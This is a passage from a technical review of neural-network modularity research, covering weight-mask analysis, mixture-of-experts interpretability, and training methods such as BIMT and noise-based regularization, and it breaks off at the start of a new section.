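Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the size of the modules and the wiring. When the two digits were often equal, the modules specialized less, because either digit gave information about the other. The modules specialized more when the inputs were letters and each module had its own set of letters.

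Limiting resources also increased specialization, but which resource mattered most depended on whether the modules shared inputs. With separate inputs, it was the number of connections between modules, because a module could learn about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, it was the number of neurons. Specialization then appeared around the point where one module became too small to recognize both digits, and it was weaker than with separate inputs. This makes sense because a module with spare neurons can learn both digits, and nothing in ordinary training discourages it.

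Less obviously, modules that fed a shared output layer specialized more than modules with separate outputs, where the larger output value determined the answer. With separate outputs, one module often determined every answer, so it had to recognize both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that one could also call this a division of labour, with one module determining the answer and the other supplying context, although their measures don't detect it.

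Specialization also changed while a network was running. In densely linked networks, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. It kept falling when the researchers added new noise to the images at every step, which made continued communication useful. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times, and a module whose digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the other one. A label such as "the first-digit module" might therefore be accurate at only some time steps.

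These networks are tiny and have one kind of task, so the exact thresholds probably don't transfer to other networks, but the general point doesn't depend on them. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, also observes that a modular design guarantees that a network combines its modules, but doesn't guarantee that they specialize.

### Finding a function with weight masks

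We can also start from a function and look for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, do this with weights instead of neurons, because two functions can pass through the same neuron while using different weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight an on-off switch with an adjustable probability of being on, initially 0.9.
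3. Run the network on one sub-task with randomly drawn switches. Adjust the probabilities to keep errors low, while a penalty pushes them all down.
4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above one half. These form the mask for the sub-task.

The switches are all-or-nothing because a mask that could rescale weights might create a new function instead of revealing an existing one. If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights that the sub-task doesn't need, and if it is too strong, the mask drops weights that the sub-task needs. The researchers therefore raise the penalty until a mask for the full task starts to reduce accuracy, then lower it slightly.

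Two measures describe how much two masks overlap. Intersection over union is the number of shared weights divided by the number that appear in either mask. Intersection over minimum divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask. If one mask has 100 weights, another has 380, and they share 90, intersection over union is 90/390, or 0.23, and intersection over minimum is 90/100, or 0.90. The masks look nearly unrelated by intersection over union, even though the larger one contains 90% of the smaller one.

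In Csordás and colleagues' first experiment, a network added or multiplied two numbers (modulo 100), using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the intersection over union between the two sets of weights could not exceed about 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied mainly on how accuracy changed when they removed weights. They still consistently found more sharing in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones, and concluded that networks have some bias towards using different weights for different functions.

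### Separate copies of the same function

A modular program would also reuse a part wherever it needs the same function. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to perform two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The additions are identical, so one set of hidden weights could serve both. The researchers trained a mask for each pair, then inverted it, which removes every weight that the pair needs. The table gives the resulting accuracy for a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers:

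| | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, without the weights for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward, without the weights for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, without the weights for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, without the weights for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is a double dissociation in networks not built from modules, but the networks learned the same addition twice, once in each set of weights. Separate inputs and outputs were enough to keep the weights separate, even though sharing them would have been more efficient. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that it is difficult for networks to bring data from different places into a common form without also changing it.

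A method that couldn't detect shared weights would produce the same result, so the researchers tested whether theirs could. They copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers, and the masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. In a separate check on image classifiers, repeated masks for the same sub-task had an average intersection over union of 93 percent.

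Reuse was also rare when a network learned to recognize digits under a series of fixed pixel shufflings. Only the first layer has to change from one shuffling to the next, yet less than 20 percent of the weights were shared until the network ran out of free ones. Scarcity increased sharing here, whereas Béna and Goodman found that it increases specialization, probably because the scarcity was in a different place. When one module is too small to do both jobs, another module has to do one of them, but a full network has no other module to use and must reuse its own weights.

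The lack of reuse limits how much modules help an analyst. If a network has learned addition in several places, an analyst who understands one copy still has to study the others, which may work differently. Csordás and colleagues found an extreme case in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They trained masks on a subset of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. In an LSTM, these masks removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the jump action, even though the commands that needed those weights follow the same rules. The network apparently stored weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule.

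### Classes in vision and language models

Masks can also identify weights specific to one class of image. For each class in CIFAR-10, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the other nine. With this mask, accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the rest. Without the weights for airplanes, networks tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found almost no such effect when they ablated clusters of neurons. The two results are compatible, because a class can have its own weights without having its own neurons. Mask training also searches for weights that the other nine classes don't need, so it is much more likely to find a selective effect than a clustering algorithm that uses no information about classes.

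Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, turn the idea into a formal test of whether a classifier can be split into parts. They make one component per class, each a masked copy of the frozen network, and let the component with the highest score decide. The network passes if three conditions hold:

- The combined components disagree with the original on at most a share ε of inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the predicted class.
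- No two components have an intersection over union above γ.
- Every component is smaller than the original by at least a share η.

The first condition is stricter than preserving test accuracy, since most test inputs may be easy cases that even a poor copy gets right. The other two conditions rule out the trivial solution of copying the whole network for every class. Distance to the boundary is hard to compute, so Lee and colleagues instead use inputs whose two highest class scores are close.

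Lee and colleagues report that transformers trained on language tasks largely pass their test, while vision models often fail. Yet most of the evidence for specialized clusters comes from vision models. Their result need not contradict the class-specific weights in CIFAR-10 networks, because they mask whole neurons or channels and look at borderline inputs. They say that masks on single weights usually give components that overlap too much. Whether a network passes also depends on the chosen thresholds. A network that passes can be split by answer, but it may not have separate parts for the steps that lead to each answer.

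### Mixture-of-experts language models

The largest networks built from separate parts are mixture-of-experts language models. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has one block of neurons that processes every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. A small component called the router multiplies the token's activations by a table of weights to get one score per expert, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The layer runs the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

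y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's list of activations, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is that expert's probability, and the sum covers only the selected experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B selects 8 of 64, so both use an eighth of their experts for each token. Developers use this design because it makes large models cheaper to run. It would also help interpretability if, for example, one expert handled medicine and another mathematics.

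Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested whether each expert handles a coherent subject (domain specialization) or a collection of narrow, unrelated features, much as a single neuron can in superposition. They call the second possibility superposed specialization. To find these features, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity using a large set of learned features, few of which are active at once.

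For each expert, they took the 20 features that most favoured its selection and had a language model describe each feature. They then sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. An expert with a coherent subject should have a count near 1, and random assignment to clusters of equal size would give about 16.6. The average was 11.3 for one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B.

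The experts are therefore far from coherent, though apparently not random. A real subject such as medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters, so expecting a count of 1 is too strict. If the clusters differ in size, random assignment would give a count below 16.6, which would make the experts look even closer to random. Reassigning the same features to experts at random would give a better baseline.

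In a second test, which did not depend on learned features, Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 kinds of text, including scientific papers, law and computer code, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from each kind of text by that kind's share of all tokens. Some experts had a high ratio for one kind, such as code, but most ratios were close to 1. Mixtral's developers had also found no obvious assignment of experts by topic in that earlier mixture-of-experts model.

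An expert without a single subject might still be possible to describe. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model examples of 45 features per expert, both where the expert was selected and where it wasn't, and asked it to explain when the router chooses that expert. A second language model then used the explanation to predict selection on 100 new passages, 15 of which did involve the expert. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that are correct with the share of actual selections that the explanation catches:

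| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict selection | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Explanation from passages where the expert has most effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp explanation | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The gain over the other methods is substantial, but the explanations remain rough. In one set of gpt-oss-20b results, they correctly predicted 64 percent of actual selections, and fewer than half of the selections they predicted were correct. They also read like lists. One expert's explanation covers bruises and other injuries, code and technical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Earlier in 2026, Herbst, Wermter and Lee reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but Lasy and colleagues note that half of the passages in that test were positive, so always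 predicting selection would score 0.67.

The paper gives two reasons why experts might collect unrelated features, but tests neither directly. First, features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, as in superposition. Second, training usually penalizes uneven use of experts. If the examples processed together cover only a few subjects, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts.

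The strongest objection comes from studies that remove experts. Lasy and colleagues cite one in which a model kept most of its ability to write code after losing half its experts, and another in which switching off a few experts changed whether a model refused unsafe requests. They reply that an expert can contribute to a behaviour without that being its only function. That is fair, but their tests measure when the router selects an expert, not what the model loses without it. They also leave open whether experts that respond to unrelated inputs apply a similar operation to them.

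### Which inferences from structure survive

The safest inferences are about what a part cannot do. A module can't use an input if no connections lead from that input to it, and an expert that the router doesn't select for a token has no direct effect on that token in that layer. An analyst tracing one token through one layer of gpt-oss-20b can therefore ignore 28 of the 32 experts. But which 28 varies from token to token, so explaining the whole model still requires explaining all the experts.

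Separate inputs are also a sign that parts may specialize. They encouraged specialization in Béna and Goodman's networks, and together with separate outputs they kept the two additions separate in Csordás and colleagues' networks. When parts have separate inputs, are small and are barely connected, it is reasonable to guess that they specialize, and an experimenter can check this by ablation.

A high modularity score doesn't justify guessing that the modules specialize, since two modules with a Q above 0.4 still mostly shared the work on a task designed for them. A low score doesn't rule out separate functions either, because two functions can use different weights but the same neurons. Even a part with an exact boundary may do many unrelated things, as the experts seem to, so an analyst who has found a module still has to find out what it does.

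## How can a network be trained to form modules?

Developers can get a network to form modules by penalizing long connections, penalizing connections between groups of neurons, starting from weights that already form groups, or making the neurons noisy. Each method has produced modules in small networks, often with little loss of accuracy. The methods differ mainly in whether the developer has to choose the number of modules and assign neurons to them in advance.

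### Penalizing long connections

Neurons in the same layer of an ordinary network are interchangeable. If we swap two of them along with all their connections, neither the network's function nor its L1 or L2 penalty changes, so training has no reason to put related neurons near each other. In a brain, longer connections cost more. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that this is why brains are much more modular than artificial networks. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), gives artificial neurons positions and makes distance costly:

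1. Space the neurons of each layer evenly along a line of width A, and stack the layers a distance y apart.
2. Train by gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the loss), but add a penalty for wiring to the loss.
3. Every 200 steps, find the k neurons in each layer with the largest total absolute weight, incoming plus outgoing. Swap each one with the neuron in its layer that gives the largest reduction in wiring, if any swap gives one.

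The loss is

loss = prediction error + λ (Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|)

Here w is a connection's weight, d is its length (the sideways distance plus y), and b is a neuron's bias. The parameter λ sets how much wiring matters compared with accuracy, and A sets how much sideways distance matters. If A is 0, all connections have the same length and the penalty is ordinary L1 regularization. In the experiments on formulas, A was 2 and y was 0.1, so a connection straight up had a length of 0.1 and one across the full width had a length of about 2.1. The same weight added about 21 times as much to the penalty on the longer connection.

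Gradient descent alone can get stuck with long connections. Suppose a useful neuron is on the right but all its inputs and outputs are on the left. To move it, gradient descent would have to build a copy on the left while dismantling the original. If the copy starts with one incoming and one outgoing weight of 0.01, it contributes only their product, 0.0001, to the next layer. But the penalty applies to the weights, which add up to 0.02, so it tends to erase the copy before it becomes useful. A swap moves the whole neuron at once without changing what the network computes. It doesn't change the n-cut either, since the graph stays the same, but it makes useful connections short enough that the penalty doesn't remove them.

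The penalty takes little computation because it needs only one length per weight. The computation for each round of swaps is proportional to n × k × L, for L layers of n neurons. Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop processor, usually in minutes and never in more than two hours.

In their clearest example, a network receives four numbers and has to compute two formulas:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

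y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The formulas share no inputs, and BIMT produced a network with two parallel modules, one connected only to x₂ and x₄ and the other only to x₁ and x₃. The swaps could also move inputs and outputs, so related inputs could end up side by side. Another network had to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One of its later layers had a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the square root. This resembles Simon's thermometer, since one number summarizes all the information the rest of the network needs.

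BIMT made no difference to accuracy on three simple tasks, including modular addition, where networks reached 100 percent with and without it. On the other tasks it had a cost:

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate formulas (above) | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Sums of shared squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Square-root formula (above) | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
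| Inferring a slope from one example | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| MNIST digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The loss on the square-root formula was about eleven times higher. Because the loss is a squared error, the typical error rose only from about 0.01 to 0.04, on a quantity that ranges from 0 to 2.8. On MNIST, the network made a third more mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also tested the separate parts of BIMT on a small regression problem, comparing ordinary training, L1 alone, L1 with distances, L1 with swaps, and the full method. The full method gave the simplest network, with two parallel modules. Its test loss was slightly higher than that of ordinary training but lower than that of L1 alone.

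They judged the modules mostly by looking at drawings of the networks, in which line thickness shows each weight's size relative to the largest in its layer. They acknowledge that the drawings look sparse partly because very thin lines are invisible to the eye. An n-cut would have been a useful check, but it could also mislead here because BIMT rewards short connections rather than separate groups. If each neuron in a long strip connected only to its near neighbours, a cut almost anywhere would cross few connections, so the n-cut would be low even though the strip has no natural boundaries. The two formulas gave clear modules because the task had two independent parts.

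### BIMT in recurrent networks

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied BIMT to recurrent networks with 400 hidden neurons arranged in a 20 × 20 grid. The networks learned 20 simple cognitive tasks modelled on animal experiments, many of which share sub-tasks. The penalty was L1 on all weights and biases, plus distance times absolute weight for each connection between hidden neurons. As in the original method, neurons could also swap places.

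In the network the researchers describe in detail, about 100 neurons remained important after training, mostly near the middle of the grid. The researchers grouped these neurons by how much their activity varied in each task, and neurons in the same group tended to be neighbours. To test this pattern, they counted the neurons that had no neighbour from their own group and compared this count with those from 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. They also measured how far each group spread out. On both measures, only BIMT networks had groups that were clearly more compact than expected by chance.

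This shows that BIMT puts similar neurons together, but not that it makes the network more modular in the sense of weak connections between groups. Training with L1 alone or without regularization doesn't favor any particular order of neurons, so those networks were bound to look random on this test even if their connections formed perfect clusters. A fairer comparison would rearrange their neurons to shorten the wiring before running the test, or compare n-cuts, which don't depend on position.

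BIMT reduced performance only slightly. On the 20 tasks, it achieved lower error than L1 for a given number of active neurons or a given total wiring length. The two methods had similar trade-offs when the researchers arranged the neurons in a line, and also on a harder set of 84 tasks, so in those cases the spatial arrangement had almost no effect on performance.

### Penalizing small eigenvalues

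Filan and colleagues tried to lower the n-cut more directly. Because a graph with k nearly separate pieces has k small eigenvalues, they added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian to the loss, each multiplied by 0.1. This makes already small eigenvalues smaller, which encourages the network to split into about four parts.

Gradient descent can only use this penalty if it knows how each weight affects the eigenvalues. For an edge of weight A between neurons i and j, the rate of change is

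∂λ/∂A = [(vᵢ − vⱼ)² − λ(vᵢ² + vⱼ²)] / Σ dv²

Here λ is the eigenvalue (not the penalty strength in BIMT), v is its eigenvector, and d is each neuron's degree. In the earlier four-neuron example, the second eigenvalue is 0.2 and its eigenvector is +1 for neurons in one cluster and −1 for those in the other. The rate is (4 − 0.4)/4 = 0.9 for an edge between clusters and (0 − 0.4)/4 = −0.1 for an edge inside one. Gradient descent therefore weakens the edges between clusters and slightly strengthens those inside them. The eigenvectors change as the weights do, so the clusters can change during training.

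To stop the network from lowering the eigenvalues by rescaling its neurons, the researchers normalized each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias so that their squares added up to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate.

Computing eigenvalues repeatedly was slow, so they tested the penalty only on small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They later found that a coding problem had caused much of the slowness. These are averages over ten networks in each condition, scored with 12 clusters:

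| | n-cut | Their shuffles | Beat all 50 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, no penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Unpruned, with penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Pruned, no penalty | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Pruned, with penalty | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut with and without pruning. But in unpruned networks it lowered the n-cut of their shuffled versions even more, so those networks became less clusterable than chance. It improved relative clusterability only in pruned networks, where the error rate rose from 6.6 to 10.4 percent. Filan and colleagues say little accuracy is lost, which is true of the unpruned networks but understates the loss in the pruned ones.

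The scores might understate what the penalty achieved, because it encourages about four clusters and the researchers measured the n-cut with 12.

### Starting from grouped weights

The other method of Filan and colleagues changes only the initial weights, after which training proceeds as usual:

1. Initialize the network in the normal way.
2. Give each hidden neuron one of c tags at random.
3. Multiply every weight between neurons with different tags by β, a number between 0 and 1.
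4. Multiply every weight between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1).

The last factor keeps the average size of a layer's weights the same. With c = 10 and β = 0.6, the values used for MLPs, the method multiplies weights between groups by 0.6 and weights inside groups by 4.6. About 46 percent of the weight between hidden layers then lies inside groups, compared with 10 percent by chance. The method takes almost no compute because it runs once and needs no eigenvalues.

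Changing the initial weights worked well in MLPs. Pruned digit networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks with ordinary initial weights and 9.20 for the same pruned networks with their weights shuffled. The share of an average cluster's connection weight that went to other clusters fell from 74 to 48 percent, while test accuracy fell from 98.4 to 98.3 percent. For clothing images, the n-cut fell from 8.69 to 6.27, and accuracy was again almost unchanged. On both datasets, all five networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, with and without pruning.

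Pruning probably accounts for part of this, because the method starts by making the weights between groups smaller and so easier to prune. Training could have undone the grouping, but evidently that would have improved performance little. These results show that a network can perform well with imposed groups, but not that the groups match any division in the task.

The method did much less for CNNs. Small CNNs trained on digits with it had an n-cut of 10.53 before pruning, compared with 10.69 for ordinary ones. They were more clusterable than their shuffles before pruning but not after. None of the VGG networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles. For these networks Filan and colleagues used β = 0.8, which puts only about 28 percent of the weight inside groups at the start, so a stronger setting might have worked better. They also report failing to make CNNs clusterable by regularization.

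### Rewarding clusters chosen in advance

Golechha and colleagues keep up the pressure throughout training. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into k equal blocks, pair the blocks, and reward the score C for every matrix they want to make modular:

loss = prediction error − λ Σ C

Computing C for a matrix with n neurons on each side takes on the order of n² steps, one per weight, and needs no clustering algorithm because the groups never change. The paper gives λ as 40 in one place and 20 in another, but reports that the results were stable across different values.

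The effect on each weight follows from the formula for C. If S is the sum of all squared weights in the matrix, then

- for a weight w inside a cluster, ∂C/∂w = 2w(1 − C)/S
- for a weight w between clusters, ∂C/∂w = −2wC/S

Rewarding C therefore makes weights inside clusters grow and weights between clusters shrink, each in proportion to its current size. Like L2 regularization, this makes unwanted weights very small but rarely exactly zero. The researchers don't describe a normalization step like the one Filan and colleagues used, so some of the gains could come from rescaled neurons.

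The researchers chose the clusters before training the network. They first tried clustering weights that changed together, but the small advantage this gave disappeared during training, so they switched to arbitrary blocks. Arbitrary blocks probably do as well because hidden neurons are interchangeable before training. Any group of 16 neurons is as good as any other, and the network can learn to put related functions in the same block.

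This argument is weaker for a model that has already been trained. Its neurons have jobs, and an arbitrary block may cut through a group that works together. In a transformer, the positions in the residual stream are also shared by every layer, so rearranging them for one layer affects all the others. Yet fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) still raised C considerably in Pythia-70m:

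| Clusters | C before | C after two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Because C squares the weights, these scores make the clusters look more separate than they are. With four clusters, three quarters of the possible connections run between clusters. If the weights inside and between clusters differ only in scale, a C of 0.966 means that the weights between clusters are about a ninth as large as those inside. They still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight, because there are three times as many of them.

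Golechha and colleagues measured how far they could raise C in GPT-2 small without harming the model. In each layer's MLP block, they separately trained the input matrix, which leads into the neurons, and the output matrix, which leads out of them, until C stopped rising or performance began to fall. In every layer except the first, they could raise C further in the input matrix than in the output matrix. These limits may be too optimistic for the whole model, because they were measured one matrix at a time, and the untouched matrices can compensate for the restricted one.

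A small transformer solved modular addition completely with every component at a C of 1. The researchers report no loss of overall performance in the models and tasks they studied, but leave the trade-off on harder tasks and larger models to future work. A layer with a C of 1 and k equal clusters can use only 1/k of its weights, so performance on harder tasks might well suffer.

### Noise that favours modules

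Modules can also form without any term based on groups or distances. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) added random noise to each neuron's activation h during training. The noise had variance σ²|h|^α, where σ sets its strength and α sets how it depends on activity. With α = 0, all neurons are equally noisy. With α = 1, the variance is proportional to activity, as in a Poisson process, a common model of how real neurons fire. With α = 2, the typical size of the noise is proportional to activity.

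The test network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and each of its four outputs was a different non-linear function of one input. Four separate modules can compute these functions, but so can a network that mixes the inputs in its early layers and unmixes them later. Networks trained without noise or with α = 0 mixed the inputs, while those trained with α = 1 or 2 formed four modules.

Mixing is vulnerable to noise because it relies on cancellation. Suppose an output should be 1, and the network computes it as the difference between two neurons with activations of 5 and 4. Both neurons also respond to an irrelevant input, whose effect cancels in the subtraction. With α = 2 and σ = 0.1, their noise has typical sizes of 0.5 and 0.4. This noise is independent, so it doesn't cancel, and the output has a typical error of about 0.64. A single neuron with an activation of 1 would have a typical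 error of 0.1.

For a network with one hidden layer, Qian and colleagues calculate the average squared error that the noise adds:

added error = σ² Σ W²|h|^α

The sum runs over the connections from hidden neurons to outputs, W is a connection's weight, and h is the activation of the neuron it comes from. With α = 0 the activations drop out, leaving ordinary L2 regularization, which doesn't favour modules. The neurons also need to be non-linear for modules to form. In a linear network, mixing can reduce the noise in one output by as much as it adds to another, and the researchers found no modules there even with α = 2. Tanh and sigmoid neurons, whose activations level off for large inputs, gave less modular networks than ReLU neurons.

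Instead of adding noise, we can add the sum of W²|h|^α over all layers to the loss. This weighted-activity penalty also produced modules, and it avoids the slow learning that noise causes. However, it is only an approximation in deeper networks. With α = 2, rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the effect of noise on the output, but it can change the penalty. Dividing the neuron's incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten lowers the penalty on the incoming connections and leaves the penalty on the outgoing ones the same. Training can therefore reduce the penalty somewhat without forming modules.

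Stronger noise made small networks more modular but less accurate. The researchers chose σ = 0.1 to roughly balance the two effects. A simpler penalty on activations alone also produced modules, but it left some neurons permanently inactive.

Dropout had a similar effect to noise with α = 2. It switches off a neuron with activation h with probability p, so the average squared change is ph², which grows with the square of the activation. This might explain why dropout made the MLPs of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. Lange and colleagues suggested that near-copies of neurons were the cause, and these could also contribute.

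The main drawback of the weighted-activity penalty is that it requires a lot of data. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples that are close together in every direction, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed for one input. If m were 10, four inputs would need about 40,000 examples and eight would need about 800 million. Their experiments showed the same exponential trend. A developer who already knows the modules can avoid needing this much data by building them into the network.

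### Attempts with language models

Liu and colleagues suggested fine-tuning language models with BIMT but tested BIMT only on toy problems. Later work has mostly used other methods. *Topoformer* (2025) gives transformer language models a brain-like spatial layout by changing how attention works. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses further training to concentrate the circuit behind a single behaviour. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies transformers in which training forces most weights to zero. The remaining weights form compact circuits, even though the loss has no term that rewards modularity.

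Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, train much larger models to form modules, including Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their method needs training data labelled by domain, such as law or code. It creates one module per domain and one shared module, then divides the weights into small groups, such as those belonging to one attention head. It gives each group a set of shares that add up to 1 and describe how much of the group belongs to each module.

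At each update, the method computes a separate gradient for every domain, showing how that domain's examples would change the weights. If the domains' gradients for a group are similar, the group's shared portion grows. If one domain's gradient is much larger than the others and points in a different direction, the portion belonging to that domain's module grows. The update then multiplies each domain's gradient by the shared portion plus that domain's own portion. For example, if a group is 20 percent shared, 70 percent law and 10 percent code, legal examples change it at 90 percent of full strength, code examples at 30 percent and examples from other domains at 20 percent.

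Meng and colleagues report no loss in performance. In their tests, CORTEX had the highest accuracy on all six artificial tasks and the largest average improvement in predicting text, and it was competitive on real domains. But these are modules in a different sense, because the method controls which examples train which weights and has no mechanism for weakening the connections between modules. A CORTEX model could therefore have specialized parts and still have a high n-cut.

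### What each method assumes about the modules

| Method | Number of modules | Which units belong to each |
|---|---|---|
| BIMT | Emerges in training | Emerges, with members close together |
| Eigenvalue penalty | Suggested by the number of eigenvalues | Emerges in training |
| Grouped initial weights | Chosen in advance | Random at the start, but training can change it |
| Rewarding C | Chosen in advance | Fixed in advance, in equal blocks |
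| Noise or weighted activity | Emerges from the task | Emerges in training |
| CORTEX | One per labelled domain, plus one shared | Learned from gradients |

Fixed blocks let an analyst know where the modules are without running a clustering algorithm. But the task may not divide into k equal parts. If one sub-task needs half of a layer's neurons and the developer has chosen four equal blocks, the network has to spread that sub-task over at least two of them, and the boundary between those blocks won't mark a division between sub-tasks.

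When the number of modules emerges from training, it can reflect the structure of the task. Qian and colleagues tested a version of their task in which the network had to mix two of its four inputs before applying the functions. With the weighted-activity penalty, the first layer formed three modules, one of which did the mixing, and the later layers formed four. When the mixing came after the functions instead, the network did the mixing in the last layer.

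The number of modules can also depend on chance. In the modular addition networks that Liu and colleagues trained with BIMT, different random starting weights produced different numbers of modules, usually an odd number. Even changes of about one millionth in the starting weights noticeably altered the final connections, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places. An analyst who finds three modules in one such network therefore can't assume that the task has three parts.

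## Are networks trained for modularity easier to analyse?

Networks trained for modularity tend to have smaller circuits, where a circuit is the part of a network that suffices to produce one behaviour. But this training also removes connections, and the experiments so far don't show whether the groups themselves help an analyst or whether there is just less network to examine. There is little evidence that the groups perform different functions. The researchers who first reported that they do, in networks trained on the score C, have since withdrawn one paper and reversed the claim in another.

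### Finding circuits by patching

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether BIMT helps an algorithm find circuits. Nainani trained five MLPs to classify handwritten digits: one without regularization, one with L1, one with L1 and distances, one with L1 and swaps, and one with all three (BIMT). The algorithm then searched each network for a circuit that detects circles and another that detects straight lines.

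The search uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another:

1. Show the network a "clean" image that has the feature, such as an 8, and record every neuron's activation.
2. Show it a similar "corrupted" image that lacks the feature, such as a 3.
3. Run the corrupted image again, but give one neuron the activation it had in the clean run.
4. Measure how far the ten output scores, or logits, now are from those of the clean run.
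5. Repeat this for every neuron, and keep the K neurons in each layer that bring the scores closest.

For example, suppose the score for the digit 8 is 9 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. If patching one neuron raises the score from 1 to 4, that neuron probably matters for telling an 8 from a 3. If the score stays at 1, the neuron probably doesn't matter.

For circles, Nainani paired 8 with 3 and 6 with 5. For lines, Nainani paired 1 with 3, 4 with 9, and 7 with 9. Here, the logit difference is the gap between the whole network's scores and the circuit's, so a lower value means a more faithful circuit. Sparsity is the share of connections missing from the circuit.

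| | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, lines | Search time, circles / lines | Sparsity, circles / lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 95.4 s / 86.5 s | 0.864 / 0.864 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 94.3 s / 86.1 s | 0.955 / 0.956 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 94.8 s / 86.9 s | 0.963 / 0.958 |
| L1 and distances | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 94.3 s / 86.5 s | 0.982 / 0.981 |
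| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 93.8 s / 84.5 s | 0.986 / 0.984 |

BIMT has the best value in every column, and Nainani concludes that it significantly improves both the quality of the circuits and the efficiency of the search. The improvement in quality over L1 is clear for circles, but for lines the difference of 0.05 is far smaller than the margins of error. Even for circles, the practical difference is modest. On images of 3 and 8, the BIMT circuit was right 97.0 percent of the time, compared with 96.1 percent for the L1 circuit.

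The margins of error come from repeating each search on 50 random samples of 500 images. They don't cover differences between training runs, because each method had only one network. Liu and colleagues found that tiny changes to the starting weights noticeably altered the connections of a BIMT network, so a second set of five networks might rank differently.

Compared with the unregularized network, BIMT reduced search time by only 1.7 percent for circles and 2.3 percent for lines. Nainani attributes this to a smaller search space, but the algorithm patches every neuron whether or not it has strong connections. Differences of this size can also arise for reasons unrelated to the search. Running 500,000 images through the BIMT network took 1.7 percent longer than through the L1 network, although trained networks of the same size do the same arithmetic. The software or hardware probably caused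 that difference, and may also have caused the saving in search time.

It is also unclear whether these circuits detect circles at all. A neuron that helps tell 8 from 3 and 6 from 5 might respond to a stroke on the left side of the image, which 8 and 6 have and 3 and 5 mostly lack. Testing the circuits on 0 and 9, which also contain circles, would help settle this.

### Why sparsity could explain the results

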